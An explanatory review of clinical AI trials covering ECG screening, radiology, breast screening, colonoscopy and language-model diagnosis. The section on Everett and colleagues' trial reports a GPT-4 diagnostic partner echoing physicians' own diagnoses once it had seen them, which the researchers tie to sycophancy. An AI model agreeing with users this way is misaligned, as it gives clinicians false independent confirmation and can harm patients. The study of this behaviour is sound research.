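Elias and colleagues at Columbia University and the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals built EchoNext, which flags a wider range of conditions, known together as structural heart disease. These include weak pumping, faulty valves, thickened heart muscle and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. They trained the program on more than 1.2 million ECGs from 230,000 patients and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

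In one experiment, 13 cardiologists and the AI program EchoNext classified the same 3,200 ECGs. The cardiologists' accuracy was 64.0% and EchoNext's was 77.3%, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. When the cardiologists could also see EchoNext's risk score, their accuracy rose only to 69%, so they would have done better by copying the program (Medical Dialogues, *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*). The researchers wrote that this "warrants further exploration" (quoted in AJMC, 2025). One plausible explanation is that a cardiologist who sees a normal-looking tracing next to a high score has to decide which to believe, and looking at the tracing again does not help if people cannot see the sign. The cardiologists also lacked the medical history and physical examination they would have in a clinic, so the result does not show that physicians should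 always defer to the score.

The team also ran EchoNext on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling their physicians. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, a news item from Elias's university department, reports that the program classed 9% as high-risk. Over the next year, 55% of those had a scan anyway, and nearly three quarters of the scans showed structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first scan. The researchers estimated that scanning the rest would have found about 2,000 more cases. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the patients without scans were as likely to be ill as those whose physicians had seen a reason to order one. But Medical Dialogues mentions a small pilot study in which 73% of high-risk participants had unrecognised disease.

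The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared EchoNext for sale in June 2026. FDA (2026) describes a test on 102,219 patients in four health systems, with a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 75.2%. Of the patients the program flagged, 62% had structural heart disease. That share would be lower in a general clinic, where the disease is less common. Everyone in the test had had an ultrasound scan within 30 days of the ECG, generally because a physician wanted one, and more than a third had structural heart disease. For leaking valves, the document estimates that the share of flagged patients who have the condition would fall from 42% to 16% if 5% of all patients had it instead of 16%. Physicians may not use EchoNext to make or confirm a diagnosis, or treat a negative result as a reason to skip follow-up. Follow-up matters because 15% of the patients whom the program did not flag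 had structural heart disease, and it missed almost half of the cases of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart.

EchoNext is spreading beyond the hospitals that developed it. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) reports that the company selling it, which Elias founded, is working with OpenEvidence to offer it to physicians. In October, the health technology company egnite (2026) announced a pilot at Stamford Health that uses AI-read ECGs to find and manage patients with structural heart disease. A trial in eight emergency departments was due to end in 2026.

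### What a flag justifies

Suppose a clinic runs a program on the ECGs of 10,000 adults, 300 (3%) of whom have a weak heart. The program's sensitivity and specificity are both 86%, close to those of Mayo's network. It correctly flags 258 of the 300 people with weak hearts and wrongly flags 1,358 (14%) of the other 9,700.

Positive predictive value = 258 / (258 + 1,358) = 16%

A patient flagged this way has roughly a one in six chance of having a weak heart, about five times the risk before the ECG. The physician is justified in believing that the risk is higher, but not that the patient has a weak heart. The higher risk is a good reason to order an ultrasound scan, which is painless, but a poor reason to tell the patient they have heart failure or to start them on years of tablets.

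The same flag means more for the breathless woman of 68 with swollen ankles. If her symptoms alone put her chance of a weak heart at 30%, a positive result would raise it to about 72%. This calculation assumes that the program works as well in patients like her and that its flag adds information the physician has not already considered. The second assumption can fail unnoticed because EchoNext uses basic demographic data as well as the tracing. A physician who treats her age as further evidence on top of a positive flag may be counting it twice.

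A predicted probability can mislead a physician more than a plain flag. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released model with the same architecture as EchoNext, on 45,878 patients at another hospital. It ranked patients nearly as well as in its developers' data, with an AUC of 0.790 against 0.820. But its average predicted probability of aortic stenosis was 40%, while only 5% of the patients had it, so a physician who took the predictions literally would have overestimated the risk eightfold on average. A simple correction based on how common each disease was in the training data removed most of the error.

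### A reason to test, and evidence for the diagnosis

Suppose a man of 55 has an ECG before a knee operation. He feels well and his tracing looks normal, but the program flags it, and an ultrasound scan then shows an ejection fraction of 35%. The removal question has different answers for the decision to scan him and for the diagnosis. Without the AI, the physician would have had no grounds for ordering the scan. But the diagnosis rests on the scan result, and would be just as well supported if the program had never existed. Similarly, a tip-off can justify a police search, but a court convicts on what the search finds. The flag is therefore part of the justification for the scan, which makes it epistemically constitutive of that decision in the weaker sense, but it is only a cause of the diagnosis.

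The man's case is less typical than it sounds. Clinicians in EAGLE's usual-care group did not receive the network's results, yet they diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 14.5% of the patients it had flagged, about three quarters of the rate in the AI group. This suggests that physicians would probably have found the problem within three months without the AI in most of the patients diagnosed after a flag.

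An ultrasound scan can test the program's flag, although rereading the tracing cannot. But patients with no flag may never have a scan, so most of the program's misses stay hidden. The scan is also not wholly independent of the program, which was trained on clinicians' reports of earlier scans. If cardiologists tend to misread a certain kind of scan, the program may have learned the same mistake, and their reading of a new scan could appear to confirm it.

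The developers also decide what counts as disease. EAGLE used an ejection fraction of 50% or less, and EchoNext uses less than 45%. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) describes a program from Bunkerhill Health that uses 40% or less. Someone at 42% counts as a case for EAGLE and EchoNext but not for Bunkerhill. The choice of threshold matters mainly when the program doesn't flag a patient, because a physician who orders a scan gets the actual figure and can judge it. A flag can also help the patient by leading physicians to consider the heart. NewYork-Presbyterian describes a person whom physicians were treating for asthma when EchoNext flagged the ECG. An ultrasound scan then showed advanced cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle.

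### When no scan can settle the matter

Some flags are harder to check. In August 2026 the FDA cleared a program that looks in ECGs for signs of pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Hodson (2026) explains in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* that diagnosing this condition typically takes an ultrasound scan of the heart and a right heart catheterisation, in which a physician passes a thin tube through a vein into the heart. Catheterisation carries some risk, so a 16% chance of disease, which easily justifies an ultrasound, might not justify a catheter. The physician would want other evidence first, such as breathlessness or signs of strain on the ultrasound.

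No one can check a prediction about the future on the day it is made. The Mayo researchers followed people whose hearts were pumping adequately at the time of the ECG. Those with a positive AI result were four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those with a negative one. Medical Xpress' *Study uses AI to create inexpensive* (2019) quotes Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, as saying that the network presumably picks up subtle changes that come before the muscle weakens.

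If the man with the knee operation had a normal ultrasound scan, his physician could treat the flag as a false alarm or as an early warning, and nothing about his heart today would show which it was. If every normal scan is taken to mean that the flag was early, no scan can count against the program. Researchers can still test the claim about groups by counting how many flagged people fall ill over the years. But if this man stays well, that does not show the prediction about him was wrong, because even at four times a risk of 1%, 96% of people would stay well.

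The physician could reasonably offer him another scan in a year or two and manage his blood pressure more carefully. Those steps are cheap and do little harm if the prediction is wrong. But they would be justified by the AI's output in a way that the diagnosis of a weak heart never was. A drug with serious side effects would need much stronger support, ideally a trial in which people with a positive flag and a normal scan did better on the drug than without it.

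### Is it any different from a blood test?

Physicians act every day on laboratory results, such as hormone levels, that they could not observe unaided. Elias describes outputs like EchoNext's as "AI-augmented biomarkers" that physicians could order routinely. The Mayo researchers likewise compared their network's accuracy with that of established screening tests, including the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). If relying on those tests leaves clinical judgement with the physician, relying on an AI-read ECG should too.

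The usual reply is that a blood test measures a named substance with a known mechanism. Physicians who suspect heart failure often measure B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases when its walls stretch. Because they know where the hormone comes from and how the body clears it, they also know when the result may mislead. For example, failing kidneys can raise the level. Physicians have no comparable way to work out whether a patient's kidney disease, or the make of the recording machine, might have produced a neural network's flag. Blood tests from different companies also measure the same hormone, while EchoNext and Mayo's network calculate their scores differently.

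This reply points to a real difference, but knowing what a blood test measures does not make it safe to rely on alone. Physicians know what PSA is, yet it is still not settled who benefits from screening for prostate cancer. Developers can also partly make up for not knowing the mechanism by testing a network in people with kidney disease or on different machines. The FDA document reports such comparisons for EchoNext by age, sex, other illnesses and ECG manufacturer. Understanding the mechanism matters most when there is no other way to check a result. If the man with the knee operation can have an ultrasound scan this afternoon, his physician loses little by not knowing what the network detected. If the scan is normal and the question is whether he will fall ill in five years, the physician has no confirming test and no mechanism to reason from, only the record of how earlier patients with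 the same flag fared.

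## Image reading: checking the AI's finding and working without it

A cardiologist who rereads a heart tracing flagged by AI usually can't see anything that would confirm or refute the finding. Radiologists can check more easily, because an AI that reads scans can mark the suspicious spot for them to examine and judge. Departments of the same hospital can differ in whether radiologists examine the spot and whether doing so shows them if the AI is right.

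### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe ten months of fieldwork at a large US teaching hospital, beginning in January 2019. They watched radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments. One looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third used hand X-rays to judge whether children's bones were maturing normally. Each department had an AI tool with published accuracy close to that of radiologists, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own view first and then looked at the AI's, which disagreed with theirs in most of the cases the researchers saw.

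In the chest department, radiologists investigated when the AI marked something they had not noted. A CT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections, and a single scan can contain hundreds of small white circles. Most are blood vessels or bone, but a few may be nodules, small lumps that can be cancerous. The radiologist scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the marked spot continued, as a blood vessel does, or ended abruptly, as a nodule does. The radiologist could also change the contrast or open an earlier scan, since a nodule that has stayed the same size for five years is probably harmless. One radiologist who faced three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation practices", a slightly misleading name, since the radiologists examined the scan and not the program. They never learned why the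 AI had marked a spot, but they could judge the mark without knowing.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at an area the AI had marked and dismissed it. In the children's department, radiologists compared each X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, whereas the AI reported ages such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9 years, then saw that the AI had put it closer to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate.

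Lebovitz and colleagues describe radiologists in these two departments as accepting or ignoring the AI's results without relating them to their own, and argue that this amounts to automation. Their argument would hold for a radiologist who accepts every result, but most of the behaviour they report is ignoring the AI, and a radiologist who does that is in effect working alone.

### Why the images made a difference

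Hanhart and Zohar attribute the contrast to what the radiologists had to look at. A CT scan offers adjacent slices, adjustable contrast and earlier scans for comparison, whereas a single hand X-ray offers almost nothing beyond what the radiologist has already seen. Their extreme case is autonomous eye screening by a program such as IDx-DR. A family doctor receives both the program's result and the photograph of the retina, but cannot check the result against the photograph. The doctor can still refer the patient to an eye specialist, though in practice that mostly happens when the result is positive.

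This explanation works well for the chest and children's departments but less well for the breast department. A mammography examination there included eight views, four of them three-dimensional, and the radiologists could zoom in, compare the two breasts and open images from earlier years. They could have used these to check the AI's marks but mostly did not.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest two further factors. The first is time, as each breast radiologist assessed more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes each. The second is whether the AI helped with what the radiologists were unsure about. Chest radiologists were most afraid of overlooking a nodule, and a circle on the scan showed them where one might be. Breast radiologists also worried about missing things, but they found it harder to decide whether an abnormality they had already seen was malignant. The tool marked a great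 many calcifications (flecks of calcium, usually harmless) without explanation, which did little to help them decide.

The fieldwork cannot show whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI, because the researchers did not have the patients' long-term outcomes. In one case, a radiologist had called a woman back because of a spot that the AI had left unmarked, and a colleague who examined the new images judged it benign. Taking the missing mark seriously might have spared the woman a second visit. But another radiologist explained that she could not cancel a biopsy just because the software had found nothing. Without a mark, the radiologist has no particular place to re-examine, only the image they have already read.

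These tools are several years old, and radiologists would probably check the marks of a more accurate one more carefully. But a better program would not add anything to an X-ray of a hand.

### Whose opinion the AI learned

The ECG programs in the previous section learned from ultrasound scans, a different and better test of the heart. Developers of imaging AI often have no better test, so they use experts' readings of the images as labels to train and evaluate the program.

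*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a companion study at the same hospital, followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. The label for each X-ray in the bone-age tool's data was the average of estimates by three paediatric radiologists. For a tool that outlines brain tumours, one of four experts drew each outline and a specialist corrected it. If two equally qualified radiologists estimate the bone age of the same hand at 8 and 9 years, the label is 8.5, and no further test can show which estimate was closer to the truth. A high accuracy figure for such a tool means that its output closely matches the labels these experts gave.

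The managers tested all five tools and found that each did worse than its published figures suggested. While looking for the reason, they began to doubt the correct answers they were testing against, which came from their own chosen experts. When they projected one expert's tumour outline on a screen, the managers disagreed about how to draw it. "There's no gold standard," one of them said of radiologists' readings. The poor results could have come from bad tools, mistaken radiologists, or differences between the methods taught at two hospitals.

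Hanhart and Zohar conclude from this study that the standard for judging diagnostic AI is "contested knowledge". That is fair for bone age but too sweeping for breast cancer, where a pathologist can examine tissue under a microscope. The developers of one mammography tool in the study had used biopsy results as labels. The hospital instead relied on opinion, comparing the tool's output with one radiologist's reading, so the trial run may have used a weaker standard than the tool's original test.

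The managers went ahead with the bone-age and tumour tools partly because their existing methods were so poor. One said that "almost anything would be an improvement". But if nobody can say what the right answer is, nobody can measure an improvement in accuracy. A program can at least be consistent. If it outlines a tumour by the same method in March and in June, a change in the measured size is more likely to come from the tumour than from a change of radiologist.

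Labels also reflect decisions about what matters. The fifth tool sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists could read the urgent ones first. Before trying it out, the managers reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many scans went to the front of the queue. The breathless woman from the first section has an enlarged heart. If that was the only finding on her X-ray, this hospital would not have prioritised the scan, and the radiologist who read it might not have known why.

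### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Breast screening allows a firmer test, because biopsies can confirm the cancers that radiologists find and a cancer registry eventually records most of those they miss. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, so radiologists, who are in short supply, spend a lot of time on healthy women's mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the MASAI trial, in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

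Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were to display only at the end of their reading. The researchers told them to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

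The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines the two reports with the interval-cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

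| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in detection, but it could explain the difference in interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues give a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers with AI. They had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that condition. Lund University announced "Fewer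 missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the result is too uncertain to show that the same would hold for others.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The researchers calculated it as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers (338 / (338 + 82) for the AI group). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have affected the woman's health, and finding those harms her by leading to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues reasonably answer that most of the extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue, and that the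 number of the least aggressive early growths did not rise. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's reports measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

### When a score replaces the second reader

Only 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10, so a single radiologist read the mammograms of more than nine in ten women. Nobody can know what a second radiologist would have seen in any of those scans.

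The remaining radiologist also saw the AI's score. Hernström and colleagues displayed it deliberately to create what they call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low scores should raise fewer false alarms there, and one who sees a 10 should look harder. This helps when the score is right. But if a woman has a small cancer and the program gives her scan a 4, she loses her second reader and the first becomes less suspicious. Sánchez cites reading experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

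The radiologists did not just follow the AI when it gave high scores. They were instructed to recall almost all the women with scores in the top 1%, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The trial offers no similar evidence about low scores, because the record would be the same whether a radiologist agreed with a low score after looking carefully or after barely looking.

How often a cancer gets a low score depends partly on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, a single radiologist would have read about one in eight of these cancers with the older version and about one in fifteen with the newer. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval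 cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second radiologist without anyone at the clinic reconsidering the policy.

The policy is a human decision. The researchers set the cut-off at 10, but a clinic with more radiologists could use two readers for scores of 8 and above. It could also use the AI to add a reading rather than remove one. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a scan with a high enough score then went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement saves radiologists no time, but a mistakenly low score leaves the woman no worse off than she would have been without the AI.

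ScreenTrustCAD also examined replacing one of the two radiologists with AI, and found detection at least as good as with both radiologists. In a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages these two results with MASAI's but advises against using the average, because the three studies addressed different questions. That seems right, since "AI in breast screening" can mean a second opinion, a replacement for a radiologist or a way to ration radiologists' time, and evidence for one of these uses is weak evidence for another.

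### Working without the AI after getting used to it

A colonoscopy study suggests that a physician's ability may change. So far, we have asked the removal question only about single decisions and assumed that this ability is fixed.

In a colonoscopy, a physician passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can analyse the video as it comes in and mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which AI raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second. The gain in the first trial was mostly in small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

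Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that physicians in Poland performed without AI, before and after AI became part of their routine. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the whole drop, physicians missed adenomas in about 60 patients per 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies that they would previously have found.

The arrival of AI may not have been the whole cause of the drop in adenoma detection. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as a demonstrated effect, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes around the same time. For example, detection could also have fallen if the later patients were younger and had fewer adenomas to find, or if busier clinics left less time for each examination. Sánchez concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting any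 loss is. His review, which covers work published up to August 2026, includes only this one study of unassisted detection after exposure to AI.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the physicians may not have lost skill. They may have grown used to a marker appearing on the screen and searched less actively when it was gone. The habit of searching actively might come back within days, while a lost ability to recognise flat, pale growths could take much longer to relearn. A better study would randomly assign physicians to work with or without AI for some months, then test all of them repeatedly without it.

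One of the chest radiologists in the US hospital provides a small counterexample. When the AI failed to load one afternoon, she messaged and then telephoned the technician, and put the scan aside to wait. When she learned that the system was down, she made up for its absence by scrolling through the images several more times, then reluctantly wrote her report. She knew that the AI was missing, and on every earlier case she had formed her own view before consulting it. Both may have helped to preserve her skill.

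MASAI could also show such an effect, because the same radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. If working with AI had weakened their unaided reading, detection in the group without AI should have fallen as the trial went on. Among the first 80,033 women, according to Sánchez, the detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Combined with the final figures, these imply rates of about 7 and 4.5 among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the advantage of AI grew because the radiologists became accustomed to it and perhaps trusted it more. But the gap also widened because detection fell in the group without AI. That fall amounts to only about eight cancers and could easily be chance. Future trials should still watch for it, because if using AI makes physicians worse at working without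 it, comparing the same physicians with and without AI will exaggerate how much it helps.

Patients probably still gain while the AI is running. Its benefit in the two colonoscopy trials, 9 to 14 percentage points, was larger than the six-point fall in Poland, although the physicians and patients were different. The loss would matter at a hospital without AI, during a breakdown, or when the AI misses something and the physician is the only safeguard.

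The same goes for a clinic as a whole. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse the scans of 342 women, who received the standard double reading instead. This was possible because the sites still had enough radiologists. A clinic that used the 44% reduction in reading workload to employ fewer radiologists would not have that reserve. If it kept them all and shared out the remaining work, a radiologist who now reads 5,000 scans a year would read about 2,800, and so would also get less practice.

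### The three questions

| | Could the physician manage without the AI? | Can the physician check the output? | Did the AI frame the judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on chest CT scans | Usually, though some nodules would go unnoticed | Yes, with other slices and earlier scans | Little, because the radiologist reads first |
| Marks on mammograms in the US hospital | Yes; radiologists mostly ignored them | In principle, but with under three minutes per patient | Little |
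| Bone-age estimates | Yes | Hardly, with one X-ray and one textbook | Little |
| Risk scores in MASAI | For most cancers, yes; for an all-clear after one reading, no | A high score, by further tests; a low one, only by another reading or by waiting | Strongly |
| Markers during colonoscopy | Perhaps less often after long use | Yes, by looking closer and testing the tissue | Partly, by drawing the eye to one place |

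The colonoscopy result complicates the first column, because "without the AI" can describe a physician who has never used the program or one who has used it for a year and then has it switched off. The second physician might miss an adenoma that they would have found before they started using it. The answer to the removal question depends on which meaning is intended, and the second matters more to the next patient. The result also affects the second column. A physician can look more closely at whatever the program marks, but noticing what it has missed takes the same skill that may have weakened.

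The all-clear in MASAI is where the AI comes closest to being part of the judgement. As with the flagged heart tracings, a diagnosis of cancer rests on the follow-up test, not the score. But about 98% of the women in the AI group were not recalled, and for most of them the all-clear rested on one radiologist's reading and a score low enough to make that reading sufficient. Under the older practice, a second radiologist's agreement would have been needed instead of the score. The score is therefore epistemically constitutive of the all-clear in the weaker sense, although the radiologist may feel that they simply read a normal mammogram.

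A woman with such a result has good reason to accept it, since only about 1.5 in every 1,000 women in the AI group later had an interval cancer. But that figure comes from one version of one AI program, used with one make of mammography machine, in a Swedish screening service whose radiologists recall unusually few women. A clinic elsewhere that adopts the same rule would need to count its own interval cancers, which would take at least two years.

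## Diagnosis with a language model: what trials show

A language model gives the physician a list of possible diagnoses and the reasons for them in ordinary sentences, which the physician can compare with the patient's history and test results. Physicians gained almost nothing from it in the best-known early trial, even though this kind of output ought to be easier to use well than a mark on a scan or a score from a heart tracing.

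### Access to a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 physicians to work through written cases. Some could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, while the others had only conventional reference sources. Sánchez gives the average scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped the physicians, even though the model scored 92% by itself.

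One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to use the model. About a third had never used such a program, and they had to work out for themselves what to type into the chat window. A second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, found a modest improvement when physicians received the facts of a case in stages, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). Several other randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning have followed the 2024 trial, and most found a larger benefit. Sánchez, whose review excludes preprints, still calls the 2024 trial the only one.

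### A program that compares its answer with the physician's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the 2024 cases and scoring but changed how the physicians and the model worked together. They recruited 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine and just over half still in specialty training. Each had an hour for up to six cases and finished about four. The cases described real patients, with their history, examination and laboratory results. They had never been published, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data.

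For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed three next steps. Two other physicians marked the answers out of 19 without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. The final diagnosis and next steps together were worth only four points.

The program was a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In the "AI second" group, 43 physicians first answered with the help of Google or medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the program. The program produced its own assessment, with five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, then pointed out where the two assessments agreed and disagreed and criticised both. The physicians could ask it questions before keeping or changing their original answers. In the "AI first" group, 27 physicians began by pasting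 in the case and saw the program's assessment before giving their own.

Physicians scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. The model alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%, which is close to the median). Both gains over conventional resources were statistically significant. The three-point difference between using AI first and using it second was not significant, and neither was the model's lead over the physicians who used it. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a real difference of a few points in either comparison.

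The order did make a significant difference to the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that would affect a patient. On this part, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group, or about a third of a point per case on a four-point scale. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is less certain than the main result.

The AI-second group's gain over conventional resources is less solid than the AI-first group's. The 75% came from the AI-second group's own first answers, so its rise to 82% compares the same physicians before and after they used AI. Some of that rise may have come from looking at the case a second time. The AI-first group answered only once, so a second look cannot explain its gain.

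### Mixed results since then

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with a much larger effect. Physicians who could consult a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who could not. Both groups had been taught about AI, so the trial cannot show how much the teaching contributed, although the paper treats the result as an argument for it. The unassisted physicians also scored low, which left a lot of room for improvement.

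In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students diagnosed diseases of the joints and related immune disorders. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without. In one case, granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students identified the disease with a model and none did without one.

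In a trial in the same field, AI improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy no more than ordinary search tools did. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 physicians from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after consulting either a certified AI product or ordinary search tools. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools. Without the search group, readers would have credited the AI with the whole rise. The AI did save time, as its users took 94 seconds per case and the search group took 206. Yesil Science warns of "rapid, highly confident errors", which is harsher than the figures justify, because the AI group was not significantly less accurate.

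Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by Tretow and colleagues of 42 studies that compared physicians with and without a language model. The average gain was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means the average physician with a model would outscore about 59% of physicians without one. The benefit varied widely between specialties and between models, so the average is a poor predictor of the gain for any one specialty or model.

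Three of the trials also tested the model by itself.

| | Physicians without a model | Physicians with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |

Physicians with a model did not do better than the model alone in any of these trials. Cardiologists who saw EchoNext's risk scores did not outperform EchoNext alone either. The trials used old models, and the gap may have widened since. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that works through a case step by step and is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A physician could gain more from such a system than from GPT-4, but would lose that larger benefit by wrongly overruling it.

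### Whose hypotheses are being tested?

A physician who sees the AI's answer first starts from the model's five ranked diagnoses. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model is more persuasive at that stage, as an earlier radiology study found. The scores fit this suspicion, because the AI-first group did better than the AI-second group on conclusions but about the same on the evidence for and against them. This would happen if some physicians adopted the model's final diagnosis without understanding the case any better. The trial cannot show whether this or something else caused the difference.

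Letting the physician go first causes a different problem, because the program's answers then move closer to the physician's. The researchers had instructed the program to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the program's own list in 48% of the sampled cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which developers can unintentionally encourage by training models on people's ratings of their answers.

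Suppose the breathless woman's physician types in her case along with three suspected diagnoses, "heart failure, chronic lung disease, anaemia", and the program returns the same three and two more. The physician may take this as independent confirmation when the program is partly repeating the list it was given. Almost all the physicians in the trial said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

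So when the AI goes first, the physician tests the model's hypotheses, but when it goes second, both may test the physician's. Software could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and adding the physician's answers only for the comparison. A few participants came close to this by mistake when they pasted in the case without their own answers.

### Advice with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how much harm physicians' readiness to follow a language model does when the model is wrong. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers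 had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9%, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the difference in scores was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, and the flawed set included sound advice for three of them. If the whole loss occurred in the other three, it averaged about 28 points per case.

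No group in this trial worked without AI, so the result shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have with no advice. The unassisted physicians in the other Pakistani trial scored only 42.6%, though the cases and markers may have been different. Mistakes of this kind are also not necessarily automation bias. A physician who accepts a plausible suggestion because they have no idea what the patient has may simply lack knowledge.

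A trial in which the model is wrong in half of the cases is also artificial. In ordinary use, errors should affect fewer patients. But a physician who has found the model right fifty times in a row may check the fifty-first answer less carefully.

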